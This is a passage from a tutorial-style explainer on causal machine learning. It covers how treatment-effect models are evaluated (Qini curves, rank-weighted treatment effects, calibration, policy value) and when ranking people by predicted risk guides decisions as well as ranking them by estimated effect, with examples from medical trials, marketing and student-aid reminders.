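No learner removes unmeasured confounding. In the earlier statin example, the drug lowered risk by 3.5 percentage points but seemed to raise it by 1.5 when cholesterol was missing from the records. With such records, the T-learner, X-learner, R-learner, DR-learner and causal forest will converge to +1.5 percentage points as the data grow. The S-learner will too, unless regularisation pulls its estimate towards zero, which is also wrong.

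Double robustness doesn't help here because it corrects for errors in the outcome or propensity models, and there may be none. Even without cholesterol in the records, the models can correctly estimate how often each group fell ill and that 40% of people took statins. Kennedy notes that the paper's guarantees apply to the difference μ₁(X) − μ₀(X), whether or not it equals the causal effect. Pre-trained models have the same limit. CausalPFN, for example, can adjust only for confounders that are in the data.

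A randomised trial solves this problem for all of these methods. The propensity is also known exactly, so the pseudo-outcomes of the transformed-outcome method and the DR-learner have the right average even if every outcome model is wrong. The T-learner's estimates can still be wrong on average if its outcome models are wrong. In the drug example, its estimates of +5 and −15 points were flawed even though doctors had treated patients at random.

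## How can an effect model be checked when no individual effect is ever observed?

Suppose a hospital fits several meta-learners to half the data from a randomised trial, and they disagree about who benefits. If these were ordinary risk models, the hospital could check their predictions against the outcomes of patients in the other half. But an effect model predicts Y(1) − Y(0), which can't be calculated for any patient because one of the two outcomes is always missing.

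*A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues, 2021) points out that individualized predictions are really averages for groups of similar people. A trial can check such an average by comparing the group's treated and untreated members. The comparison is fair only if the analyst forms the groups using information from before the random assignment. Sorting patients by how they felt a month into treatment, for example, would undo the randomisation.

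### Squared error against a stand-in

One option is to replace the missing effect with the transformed outcome Y*, whose average equals the effect. Suppose a drug cuts everyone's risk of death from 10% to 5%, and half the test patients received it. Each death then counts as +2 among treated patients and −2 among untreated ones, and each survivor counts as zero. A perfect model, which predicts a change of −0.05 (5 percentage points) for everyone, has an average squared error of 0.2975 against these values, compared with 0.3000 for a model that predicts no effect.

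*Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data* (Bokelmann and Lessmann, 2022) shows that the gap between two models' scores equals, on average, the difference in their true squared errors, provided the trial assigned treatment with a known probability. In this example, that difference is 0.0025. But nearly all of each score is noise, so it would take about 1,900 test patients for the gap to reach twice its standard error, even though this comparison is easy because one of the models misses the effect entirely.

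### A Qini curve by hand

Marketers usually ask a simpler question, whether the model puts people in the right order. The Qini curve, which Radcliffe proposed in 2007, sorts the test customers by predicted uplift, highest first. At each cut-off, the analyst counts only the people above it and calculates

gain = purchases by contacted customers − purchases by controls × (number contacted ÷ number of controls).

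Here are twelve customers, half of them contacted at random:

| Rank by predicted uplift | Contacted (bought) | Controls (bought) | Gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2 (2) | 1 (0) | 2 − 0 × 2/1 = 2 |
| 4–6 | 1 (1) | 2 (1) | 3 − 1 × 3/3 = 2 |
| 7–9 | 1 (0) | 2 (1) | 3 − 2 × 4/5 = 1.4 |
| 10–12 | 2 (0) | 1 (0) | 3 − 2 × 6/6 = 1 |

The curve therefore runs through 0, 2, 2, 1.4 and 1. Every model's curve ends at the same point, because the last row covers everyone. The curve for a random order would climb, on average, in a straight line from 0 to 1. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 1.475 under the model's curve, compared with 0.5 under the random line. The difference, 0.975, is the Qini coefficient. *Adapting Neural Networks for Uplift Models* (2020) notes that this coefficient can be negative, unlike an AUC.

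A common form of the uplift curve multiplies the difference in purchase rates by the number of all customers above the cut-off, not just those contacted, so its first point here would be 3. *Rankability-enhanced Revenue Uplift Modeling Framework for Online Marketing* (2024) mentions several variants in recent use, so readers need to check the formulas before comparing areas across papers.

*Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026), a study of a national programme for measuring blood pressure at home, interprets the slope of the curve. A rising stretch indicates persuadable patients, a falling one suggests sleeping dogs, and a flat one indicates patients whose outcome doesn't depend on the programme. The last interpretation is too strong, because the curve is also flat where benefits and harms cancel out.

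The curve is also noisy. If one of the two contacted customers in the top row hadn't bought anything, the coefficient would have been 0.6. Larger tests have the same problem because each point on the curve is essentially an estimate of an average effect (*Heteroscedasticity-aware stratified sampling to improve uplift modeling*, 2024). Suppose a firm tests a model on 10,000 customers, contacts half and sells to about 5%. The top tenth contains 500 contacted customers and 500 controls, so its estimated uplift has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Many campaigns have a smaller effect than that. Bokelmann and Lessmann reduce the noise by first subtracting each person's predicted outcome from the actual one, using a model fitted on separate data. In their tests this reduced the sample needed by roughly 10%, a useful but small improvement.

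Radcliffe's formula also assumes that everyone had the same chance of being contacted. If a firm mostly contacted its keenest customers, the curve could rise steeply even if contact had no effect.

### A better AUC and a worse Qini curve

A firm has 1,000 customers of each of four kinds and emails a random half of each:

| | Buy if emailed | Buy if not |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal, opens emails | 60% | 50% |
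| Loyal, ignores emails | 50% | 50% |
| New, opens emails | 20% | 10% |
| New, ignores emails | 10% | 10% |

Two analysts each build a T-learner. The first uses only loyalty, and predicts purchase rates of 55% and 50% for loyal customers with and without an email, and 15% and 10% for new ones. These predictions have an AUC of 0.74. But the estimated uplift is 5 percentage points for everyone, so the model can't rank customers by uplift and its Qini coefficient is zero.

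The second analyst's model uses only whether customers open emails. It predicts that those who do will buy 40% of the time if emailed and 30% if not, and that the rest will buy 30% of the time either way. Its AUC is only 0.54, but it ranks every customer who responds to emails in the top half. In that half, 400 of the 1,000 emailed customers buy, compared with 300 of the 1,000 controls. The gain at the halfway point is therefore 100 sales, compared with 50 for a random order, and the Qini coefficient is 25.

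A firm that chose between these models by AUC would pick the one that is useless for targeting. Loyalty explains most of the variation in who buys, so a model can have a high AUC without capturing any effect of the emails.

### Rank-weighted average treatment effects

The Qini coefficient belongs to a larger family of measures. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, start with the benefit of treating only the top-ranked share u of people:

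TOC(u) = average effect in the top share u − average effect in everyone.

A rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, is a weighted average of this quantity over all possible shares:

RATE = ∫ α(u) × TOC(u) du, for u from 0 to 1.

Setting α(u) = u gives the Qini coefficient, expressed per person. Setting α(u) = 1 gives AUTOC, which puts more weight on the top of the ranking. Suppose one treatment helps a tenth of people by 30 points and another helps half of them by 6 points, so both have an average effect of 3 points. With perfect rankings, the Qini coefficient is 1.35 for the first treatment and 0.75 for the second, while the AUTOC is 6.9 for the first and 2.1 for the second.

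In simulations with 400 people, AUTOC was better at detecting benefits concentrated in a small group, and the Qini coefficient was better when effects varied across most of the population. Yadlowsky and colleagues suggest starting with AUTOC when in doubt.

To estimate either measure, they replace each person's missing effect with Y* or with the DR-learner's pseudo-outcome. In a trial, both substitutes equal the true effect on average. With ordinary records, the method needs overlap, recorded confounders and good estimates of the propensities and outcomes. They compute confidence intervals by repeating the calculation on random halves of the data.

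The method uses only the order in which patients are ranked, so it can evaluate an effect model, a risk score or a rule of thumb in the same way. Yadlowsky and colleagues applied it to two trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment, SPRINT (9,069 patients in the analysis) and ACCORD-BP (4,535). They tested five rankings on each trial, training them on the other trial where necessary. All ten confidence intervals included zero. SPRINT had stopped early because the average benefit was clear, so a trial can be large enough to establish that a treatment works but too small to show who benefits most. Earlier studies had reported that benefit differed between patients in these trials. After corresponding with the researchers behind those studies, Yadlowsky and colleagues found problems in method or reporting that would tend to invalidate some of the findings.

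With 320,000 test users from an advertising experiment, the intervals were clearly above zero. For visits to the advertiser's site, an effect model had a 25% higher AUTOC than a model that predicted who would visit anyway, but their Qini coefficients were almost equal. The effect model did better only in about the top tenth of users.

### Calibration of predicted effects

If a model doubled all its estimated effects, its ranking measures would stay the same. That matters to a doctor weighing a drug's benefit against its side effects. An effect model is calibrated if, among people with a predicted effect of δ, the average effect really is δ:

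E[Y(1) − Y(0) | τ̂(X) = δ] = δ.

The obvious check is to divide the trial's patients into groups by predicted effect and compare each group's average prediction with the difference in death rate between its treated and untreated patients. With 2,000 patients in four groups and a 10% risk of death, each observed difference has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated model would seem to be off by about that much in a typical group.

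Xu and Yadlowsky (2022), in *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, correct for this. Let Δᵢ be patient i's predicted effect, Γᵢ the stand-in for the true effect (Y* or the pseudo-outcome), and Γ̄₋ᵢ the average stand-in among the other patients in the same group. Their estimate of the squared calibration error is the average of

(Γᵢ − Δᵢ) × (Γ̄₋ᵢ − Δᵢ).

The two factors contain noise from different patients, so the noise averages out instead of being squared. The researchers also advise against only testing whether a model is perfectly calibrated, since a small study will rarely reject perfect calibration. The analyst should choose a tolerable error and test whether the data rule out a larger one.

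Groups are still a nuisance, because the result can depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries. Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026), in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, avoid them by keeping a running total. They sort patients from the smallest predicted benefit to the largest and, after each patient k, calculate

(1/n) × [k × (untreated death rate − treated death rate among the first k) − sum of the first k predicted benefits].

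For a calibrated model, this total fluctuates randomly around zero. If the model overestimates the differences between patients, the total rises at first, because patients with low predictions benefit more than predicted, and then falls.

They tried this on GUSTO-I, a trial of two clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. A model developed on 13,342 patients outside the United States showed no clear pattern of miscalibration in 17,168 American patients (p of about 0.06). A model developed on a tenth as many patients showed the rise and fall very clearly. Even so, the first model understated the average benefit, which was only 1.2 percentage points, by about 0.45 points. On a random tenth of the American patients, its apparent error grew to 1.7 points while the p-value rose to 0.41, so a high p-value in a small sample is poor evidence of calibration. In Sadatsafavi and colleagues' simulations,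 the test had limited power with 500 patients and worked well with 10,000. It is designed for randomised trials with yes-or-no outcomes.

### The value of a rule

If a hospital already knows how it will use the model, it can estimate the policy value directly. It applies inverse-propensity weights to the trial patients who happened to receive what the rule would have given them:

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} × Yᵢ ÷ P(Aᵢ | Xᵢ).

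For example, a trial has 1,000 patients of each of two types and treats a random half. The rule would treat only type 1.

| | Deaths among 500 treated | Deaths among 500 untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 50 | 80 |
| Type 2 | 35 | 30 |

The treated type 1 patients and the untreated type 2 patients received what the rule recommends. Eighty of them died, and each death counts twice, so the rule's estimated death rate is 160 ÷ 2,000, or 8%. The rate is 11% if no one is treated and 8.5% if everyone is.

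Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, argue that a rule should also do better than treating the same share of people at random. Without this comparison, a poor rule can look good simply because it treats more patients. In this example, treating a random half of the patients gives 9.75%, so 1.25 points of the improvement come from treating half the patients and 1.75 points from the rule's choice of which half.

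The rule's advantage over treating everyone is much less certain. It is 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.8, and depends entirely on type 2 patients. A new trial of the rule itself might not estimate this advantage more efficiently. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) explains that assigning people first to a rule and then to treatments adds randomness, so evaluating the rule with data from an ordinary trial can be more precise.

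Without randomisation, the analyst has to estimate the propensities, and unmeasured confounding can make a bad rule pass the check. In the earlier example, a rule that withheld statins from everyone without cholesterol records could pass for this reason.

### Choosing the best of many models

Each of these estimates can be unbiased for a single model and still mislead when an analyst tries twenty models and reports the best. Suppose all twenty are useless, and their estimated gains have independent errors with a standard error of one point. The best will appear to gain about 1.9 points on average. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain this in *Valuing Winners* with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the highest true value.

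Choosing the top-scoring option may still be sensible. In their simulations, it was the best way to avoid a poor choice when the options really differed. But the top score itself is unreliable, and the simplest remedy is to estimate it again on people whose data were not used to make the choice. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?*, for example, selects models by the area under the Qini curve within the training data, then draws the final curves on a separate test set.

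The problem gets worse when an analyst uses a model both to choose the rule and to fill in the missing outcomes. The rule then favours whichever options the model overrates, and the evaluation repeats the error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found 55 papers from ten years of *Management Science* that reported gains from such rules, and 53 of those papers used a model to evaluate the rules. They also simulated placing refugees in cities, using data in which no rule could beat random placement. The usual method still reported employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22% to 75%, although one of the teams has since developed estimates that don't depend on a model of the missing outcomes.

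Fitting a second model on separate data doesn't necessarily help, because both models may be wrong in the same way. For example, a drug's benefit might rise steadily with the dose up to 99% of the maximum, then drop sharply to nothing at the full dose. A straight line would fit almost all the data very well, however many patients there were, but it would recommend the maximum dose and predict nearly the full benefit. A straight line fitted to a new sample would make the same mistake. Bastani and colleagues recommend using the weighted estimate above on held-out trial data. An outcome model can safely reduce that estimate's noise, as in the DR-learner.

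Small trials rarely have enough participants for a separate test set, so analysts often split the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth and rotate. In *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, Wager (2024) simulated trials of 1,000 people in which the treatment had no effect on anyone. Combining the five tests as if they were independent falsely indicated differences in benefit 9.7% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The tests aren't independent because each part is also used to train the models tested on the other parts.

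Wager's alternative trains on the first part and tests on the second, then trains on the first two and tests on the third, and so on. Its false-alarm rate was 5.2%. When benefits differed, it detected the difference 66% of the time, compared with 21% for an older method that takes the median of the five p-values. Analysts who keep the usual rotation need a correction suited to this problem. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) finds that standard corrections for overlapping training sets can be too strict or too lenient, depending on the number of characteristics and parts.

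## When is a plain outcome prediction enough to guide a decision?

Some decisions need only a prediction of the outcome, not an estimate of an effect, which takes a trial or strong assumptions to produce and a lot of data to check. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. An official considering paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but a commuter who sees clouds and considers taking an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is.

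To put this in symbols, let a be the action, Y the outcome and u(a, Y) the payoff. The gain from doing slightly more of a is

du/da = ∂u/∂a + ∂u/∂Y × dY/da.

The first term is the value of the action if the outcome, Y, stays the same. It requires a forecast of Y because the action's value can depend on the outcome, as an umbrella is more useful in the rain. The second term is the value the action adds by changing Y, so it requires an estimate of the action's effect. Umbrellas don't change the weather, so their second term is zero. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, which makes its first term zero.

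The commuter relies on one causal fact, that umbrellas keep people dry, but nobody needs a study to learn it. An umbrella cuts the risk of getting wet from the chance of rain to zero, so its benefit equals the risk without it. The forecast is enough because we already know that the benefit rises with the risk.

### Hip and knee replacements

Around 500,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, have joints replaced each year because of arthritis. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it is futile for someone who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues tried to predict which patients those would be. Of 98,090 patients who had a hip or knee replaced in 2010, 1.4% died within a month and another 4.2% died in the next 11 months. The researchers excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may have caused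 some of them.

The researchers trained a lasso on two-thirds of the patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Of the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% died between one and twelve months after surgery, as did 24.2% of the riskiest 10%. The 43.5% comes from the paper's table; the text gives 56%, but the lower figure fits the statement that these patients accounted for a tenth of all futile operations.

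The researchers then simulated reassigning the riskiest 10% of operations to other eligible people with middling predicted risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, more than three for each futile operation avoided.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much those people stood to gain. Kleinberg and colleagues found that physical therapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain didn't vary significantly with predicted risk, which suggests that the riskiest patients weren't in greater need. But these are only indirect signs of how much surgery would help. The predictions for the substitutes are also uncertain, because the model was trained on patients whom surgeons had agreed to operate on. Doctors may have passed over others because of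 frailty that insurance claims don't record.

The economist Susan Athey replied to this line of work in *Science* in 2017. She summarises her reply in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019), accepting that people who will almost certainly die soon shouldn't get a new hip. But finding the people at risk is different from finding those whom an intervention helps most, and the second task usually needs a randomised or natural experiment. Chipman (2017) reports in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot* that Athey considers it much harder to work out which of the remaining patients should come first.

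Suppose a new hip is worth 3 units to a patient in severe pain and 1 unit to a patient in mild pain, provided they live out the year. If the first has a 24% chance of dying and the second a 3% chance, the expected gains are about 2.3 and 1.0, so giving the operation to the second patient instead would be a mistake. Mortality predictions are most useful for ruling out patients who are nearly certain to die, but few patients are, since more than half of even the riskiest 1% survived.

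### When risk and benefit have the same order

Joint surgery isn't meant to prevent death, but many treatments are meant to prevent the very outcome that a model predicts. Suppose such a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same fraction r. If p is a patient's untreated risk, the risk with treatment is (1 − r)p, so

benefit = p − (1 − r)p = r × p.

If a treatment cuts every patient's risk by the same proportion, ranking patients by their predicted risk without treatment also ranks them by benefit, even if nobody knows the proportion. For example, a drug that cuts risk by a quarter lowers a 4% risk by 1 percentage point and a 20% risk by 5. An umbrella is the extreme case, where the action removes all of the risk of getting wet from rain, so the benefit equals the predicted risk.

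The fraction can be smaller for people at higher risk, as long as the risk multiplied by the fraction still rises with risk. In the invented hospital with three groups, group C had twice the untreated risk of group A, but the drug cut C's risk by only 2.5%, compared with 75% for A, so C benefited less than A.

Logistic regression makes a different assumption, that treatment lowers the log-odds by a constant amount. This means that it multiplies the odds by a constant θ, and some algebra gives

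benefit = p(1 − p)(1 − θ) ÷ [1 − (1 − θ)p].

The benefit is small when p is near zero, because few people would have died without treatment. It is also small when p is near 1, because death remains very likely even if treatment halves the odds. The benefit is largest at p = 1 ÷ (1 + √θ), which is 59% for a treatment that halves the odds.

| Untreated risk | Benefit if treatment halves the risk | Benefit if treatment halves the odds |
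|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 4.7 points |
| 20% | 10 | 8.9 |
| 40% | 20 | 15.0 |
| 60% | 30 | 17.1 |
| 80% | 40 | 13.3 |
| 90% | 45 | 8.2 |

If a treatment lowers everyone's odds of a bad outcome by the same proportion, the absolute benefit is largest at an untreated risk above 50%. So if nobody's untreated risk is higher than 50%, ranking people by risk also ranks them by benefit. This condition holds in most preventive medicine, but not for the sickest patients in intensive care.

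### The PATH statement

Doctors have long used this link to reserve costly or risky treatments for patients in more danger. A treatment whose side effects are as bad as h percentage points of risk is worth giving when r × p is greater than h. If r is 25% and h is 1 point, the treatment is worth giving to people whose untreated risk is above 4%.

In 2020 an expert panel turned the idea into guidance for analysing trials, the Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) statement. As Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020), in *Using Group Data for Individual Patients*, explain, evidence-based medicine has tended to apply a trial's overall result to every patient, partly because comparing subgroups one variable at a time works badly. A patient is old or young, diabetic or not, and male or female all at once, and a risk score combines such facts into one number. Selby, Maas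 and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, describe the method, which the statement calls risk modelling:

1. Predict each patient's risk of the trial's outcome from characteristics recorded before treatment, preferably using a validated model from elsewhere.
2. Divide the patients into groups chosen in advance, such as quarters of predicted risk.
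3. Compare treated and untreated patients within each group, and report both the absolute and the relative effect.

The third step tests whether benefit rises with risk. The panel recommends risk modelling whenever a trial finds an overall effect. It recommends estimating individual effects directly when there are established or strongly suspected reasons for them to differ, because searching through many possible reasons tends to produce false findings.

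If no outside model exists, researchers can build one from the trial's own patients, both treated and untreated. Using observed risk can be an error outside a trial, but trial patients all had the same chance e of being treated. Their observed risk is therefore (1 − er)p, which ranks patients in the same order as p if r is constant.

Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports that cited the statement and analysed data from 162 trials. Of 31 analyses that used risk modelling, 23 reported differences in benefit. In 13 of these, only the absolute benefit varied with risk, as a constant r would imply. In the other ten, the relative effect varied too:

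| Where the relative benefit was greater | Analyses |
|---|---|
| Patients at higher risk | 5 |
| Only patients in the middle of the risk range | 3 |
| Only patients at the lowest risk | 2 |

A hospital that treated the riskiest patients first would have done well in the first of these rows and badly in the other two. Ranking patients by risk is a sensible starting point in medicine, but it fails often enough to be worth checking.

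Selby and colleagues judged 87% of the differences found with risk models to be credible, compared with 32% of those found with effect models. The gap is partly due to their criteria, which are easier to meet when an analysis tests a single factor with prior support, as risk-model analyses do. Only ten of the 41 effect-model analyses had been checked on outside data.

Researchers can use the same method on ordinary records if they adjust for confounding within each risk group. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* compares two types of blood-pressure drug this way. For patients at low risk of a heart attack, the choice between them made a negligible absolute difference to the three outcomes the drugs were meant to prevent.

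### Biased predictions and noisy effects

Ranking by risk can work better than ranking by estimated effect, even when risk and benefit don't match perfectly, because risk is much easier to estimate. Fernández-Loría and Provost argue this for targeted advertising and similar decisions. An outcome model gives a badly biased estimate of the effect, but the bias doesn't matter for ranking as long as the order is right.

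Suppose a drug cuts risk by a fifth, from 20% to 16% in one group and from 10% to 8% in another, and a hospital can treat only one group. It has trial data on 500 treated and 500 untreated patients from each group. The true benefits differ by 2 percentage points, but the estimate of that difference has a standard error of 3 points. If the hospital uses an effect model to choose the group with the larger estimated benefit, it will choose the wrong group about 25% of the time. The untreated risks differ by 10 points, with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the hospital instead uses an outcome model, fitted only to the untreated patients, to choose the group with the higher risk, it will almost never choose the wrong one, even though the predicted risks of 20% and 10% are not estimates of benefit. The effect model would need data on about nine times as many patients for the hospital to choose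 correctly 97.5% of the time.

If the drug instead lowered risk by 2 points in the first group and 4 in the second, the outcome model would be wrong almost every time, and more data would only make it more consistently wrong. The effect model would still be right about three-quarters of the time. Fernández-Loría and Provost accordingly recommend considering outcome models when:

- outcomes and effects are correlated
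- outcomes are easier to estimate than effects
- the organisation only needs to rank people

These conditions interact, since a moderate correlation may be enough if effects are very hard to estimate. The third condition also means that an outcome model can't determine whether an advertisement is worth its cost.

Fernández-Loría and Provost compared the two approaches on almost 14 million users from an experiment by Criteo, an advertising company, which showed advertisements to a random 85%. One decision tree estimated the advertisement's effect on purchases and similar actions. Another predicted those actions without the advertisement, using only data from unexposed users, less than a sixth of the total. On held-out users, targeting based on the second tree worked at least as well as targeting based on the first, whatever share the firm targeted. This shows that an outcome model can match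 or beat an effect model, but a single causal tree is a fairly weak comparison. When Yadlowsky and colleagues compared rankings on advertising data, their effect model did better than an outcome model among the top tenth of users. Fernández-Loría and Provost also acknowledge that outcome models have done poorly in campaigns to retain customers, where contact can drive some people away.

An effect model trained on confounded records can also guide decisions better than one trained on a small experiment, even though its estimates are biased. Suppose a firm should contact a customer if the effect of doing so is above 1 point, and the true effect is 3 points. A small experiment gives estimates that are right on average but have a standard deviation of 3 points, so the firm makes the wrong choice 25% of the time. A large set of confounded records gives estimates that average 2 points with a standard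 deviation of 0.5, so the firm is wrong only 2% of the time. But if confounding pulled the average down to 0.5 points, the firm would be wrong 84% of the time. It couldn't tell from the records alone which of these two situations it was in.

### Choosing well with rough estimates

An effect model can also have small errors and still get the order wrong. *Metalearners for Ranking Treatment Effects* (2024) gives an example with six people:

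| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Model 1 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Model 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Model 2's squared error is over six times as large as model 1's, but it ranks everyone correctly. One response is to train models to rank people directly, as *Rank-Learner* (2026) does by comparing people in pairs. However, model 1's mistakes reduce the total effect only slightly, because it misorders people whose effects are nearly the same. With two places, it picks the first and fourth people, for a total effect of 0.35 instead of the best possible 0.37.

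*Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) proves that choosing which groups to treat usually takes less data than estimating each group's effect accurately. The setting is M groups, such as schools, whose average effects lie between 0 and 1, and a budget that covers some of them. Estimating every group's effect to within ε takes a sample proportional to M/ε². Choosing groups whose total effect is within a fraction ε of the best possible usually takes only about M/ε, because estimates accurate to about √ε are enough.

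Suppose each estimate is off by at most ρ. Only groups whose effects are within about 2ρ of the cut-off can end up on the wrong side. If the effects are spread fairly evenly, those groups make up roughly a share ρ of the total, and each mistake causes a loss of roughly ρ. The overall loss is therefore about ρ², so estimates accurate to within √ε keep it to about ε. For a loss of 1%, estimates would need to be within 0.1 rather than 0.01, which would take a hundredth of the sample. This calculation ignores large constants. For the typical bell-shaped distributions in the paper, the guarantee needs estimates roughly five to fourteen times more precise than √ε.

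The theorem fails if too many groups cluster just far enough from the cut-off to matter. For example, with ε at 1%, half the groups might have an effect of 0.48 and half 0.52. Choosing at random would then achieve about 96% of the best total, which misses the 99% target only slightly. Treating about 3% more groups would be enough to reach the target.

Casacuberta and Hardt also ran simulations based on five trials, on subjects ranging from small school classes to acupuncture for headaches. On average, their method missed its target for fewer than 5% of possible budgets, and adding one more group always fixed the shortfall. They treated the effects estimated from each full trial as the truth, but noise in those estimates may make groups look more different than they are. The simulations also sampled each group's effect directly, while a real trial must compare treated and untreated people,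 which is noisier.

This result weakens one reason for settling for a risk score, because a trial too small to measure each group's effect well may still be large enough to choose between groups. The result is less helpful when individuals are described by dozens of characteristics, because M is then enormous. It also accounts only for noise in the estimates, not for bias from confounding.

### Models trained on treated patients

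The arguments for ranking by risk all concern untreated risk. They don't justify using a model that learned from patients whom doctors had already treated, even if the treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same fraction. In this invented example, a drug cuts risk by 80% and doctors have given it mostly to patients in the greatest danger:

| Untreated risk | Share treated in the past | Observed risk | Benefit of the drug |
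|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10% | 8 points |
| 20% | Half | 12% | 16 points |
| 40% | All | 8% | 32 points |

Ranking patients by untreated risk would be perfect here, but ranking them by observed risk puts those who benefit most last, because past treatment lowered observed risk most for the people it helped most. Fernández-Loría and Provost's defence of biased models doesn't apply to this case. They expect bias to be harmless or useful when it exaggerates the largest effects, but this bias understates them.

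Kleinberg and colleagues could train on surgical patients because they assumed that joint surgery doesn't change the risk of dying later in the year. Hospital care for pneumonia, however, affects the risk of death. If every past patient had received the same care and it had cut everyone's risk by the same fraction, the observed risks would be too low but still in the right order. But the doctors explained the asthma rule by differences in the care patients had received.

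## Does choosing people by estimated effect beat choosing them by risk?

One randomised trial is enough to compare the two rules, but until recently hardly anyone had compared them. In the studies so far, mostly from marketing, education and aid to poor households, ranking people by estimated effect usually did at least as well as ranking them by risk. But in several studies, the data were too weak to show a clear difference.

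### A helpful phone call that drove customers away

Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, worked with a South American mobile phone company that wanted to reduce churn, the share of customers who leave. They selected 64,147 customers who kept exceeding their monthly allowance and would have saved money on a bigger plan. The company phoned a random 54,089 of them, recommended a bigger plan, and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months if they switched. Over those three months, 10.0% of the customers it called left, compared with 6.4% of the 10,058 it didn't call.

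Only 828 customers accepted the offer, and 5.9% of them left. A manager who compared just these customers with the control group would have concluded that the campaign had worked. The researchers suggest that the call broke customers' habit of staying put and drew attention to how much they had been overspending. In support of the first explanation, 8.2% of the customers who turned the offer down switched plans anyway, compared with 6.5% of the control group.

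The study didn't set one targeting rule against another, but its figures suggest that risk would have been a poor guide to whom the call would harm:

| Customers' past spending | Left without a call | Left after a call | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6.1% | 8.8% | 2.7 points |
| Erratic | 6.7% | 11.5% | 4.8 points |
| Rising | 6.6% | 9.0% | 2.4 points |
| Falling | 6.3% | 10.9% | 4.6 points |

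Without a call, these groups were almost equally likely to leave, but the call raised that likelihood nearly twice as much in some groups as in others. Ascarza and colleagues say the customers who reacted worst were already at higher risk. They base this largely on a model fitted to all the customers, 84% of whom had received the call, so it mostly reflects the risk of leaving after a call. In the control group, customers with falling spending were slightly less likely to leave than those with rising spending.

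The researchers also looked for customers the company could safely call. Among 2,565 customers with steady spending who exceeded their allowance by relatively little, churn was 8.1% with the call and 8.8% without it. The difference has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the call may have been harmless for this group, but there is no good evidence that it helped.

### Risk of leaving versus response to an offer

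Companies usually aim retention offers at the customers most likely to leave. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) tested this practice with two field experiments, at a wireless provider and a membership organisation. She used the experiments to estimate how each customer would respond to the offer, then simulated campaigns that targeted customers by estimated response or by risk of leaving. Targeting by estimated response reduced churn more for both organisations (Grewal, 2019, *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*). Ascarza concludes that some retention programmes fail because they target the wrong customers, not because the offer is wrong.

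Keeping a customer isn't always worth the cost of the offer. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* therefore ranks customers by the expected change in profit, which includes the cost of the offer and what the customer spends afterwards. In two field experiments, campaigns that used this approach were significantly more profitable than those that used competing models.

A campaign aimed at high-risk customers can still work. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* describes a trial in which a telecommunications company called a random subset of its likely churners. The calls reduced their churn rate by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2%. This shows that the calls helped, but not that likely churners were the best customers to call.

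### Reminders to apply for student aid

American college students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural-science organisation, sent extra texts and emails about the deadline to randomly chosen community-college students. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) analysed the results in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*. In 2017, with 25,167 students, the reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43%, a gain of 6.4 percentage points. In 2018, with 40,638 students, they raised it from 38% to 50%, a gain of 12.1 points.

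The researchers then asked what would have happened if the university could have reminded only half the students. They used the 2017 data, which had a much larger control group, and tested each rule on students whose outcomes they had not used to build it.

| Who gets a reminder | Share who apply on time | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 36.5% | None |
| The half least likely to apply | About 38.5% | Less than a third |
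| A random half | About 40% | Half |
| The half with the largest effects, by causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, by a simpler model | About 41.7% | 75% |

Reminding the students least likely to apply, who seemed to need it most, worked less well than reminding students at random. Reminding those most likely to apply worked well, and it beat choosing with the causal forest when the university could remind a large share of students. A plain outcome model would therefore have been good enough for a university that chose to remind the likely applicants, but either choice could have seemed reasonable before the trial.

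The pattern fits a treatment that multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount, which helps most when the risk is near 50%. The average risk of not applying on time was 63%, and the students at highest risk were well above the level where the treatment would help most. Some of these students had already dropped out, and reminders had less effect on students who were no longer enrolled.

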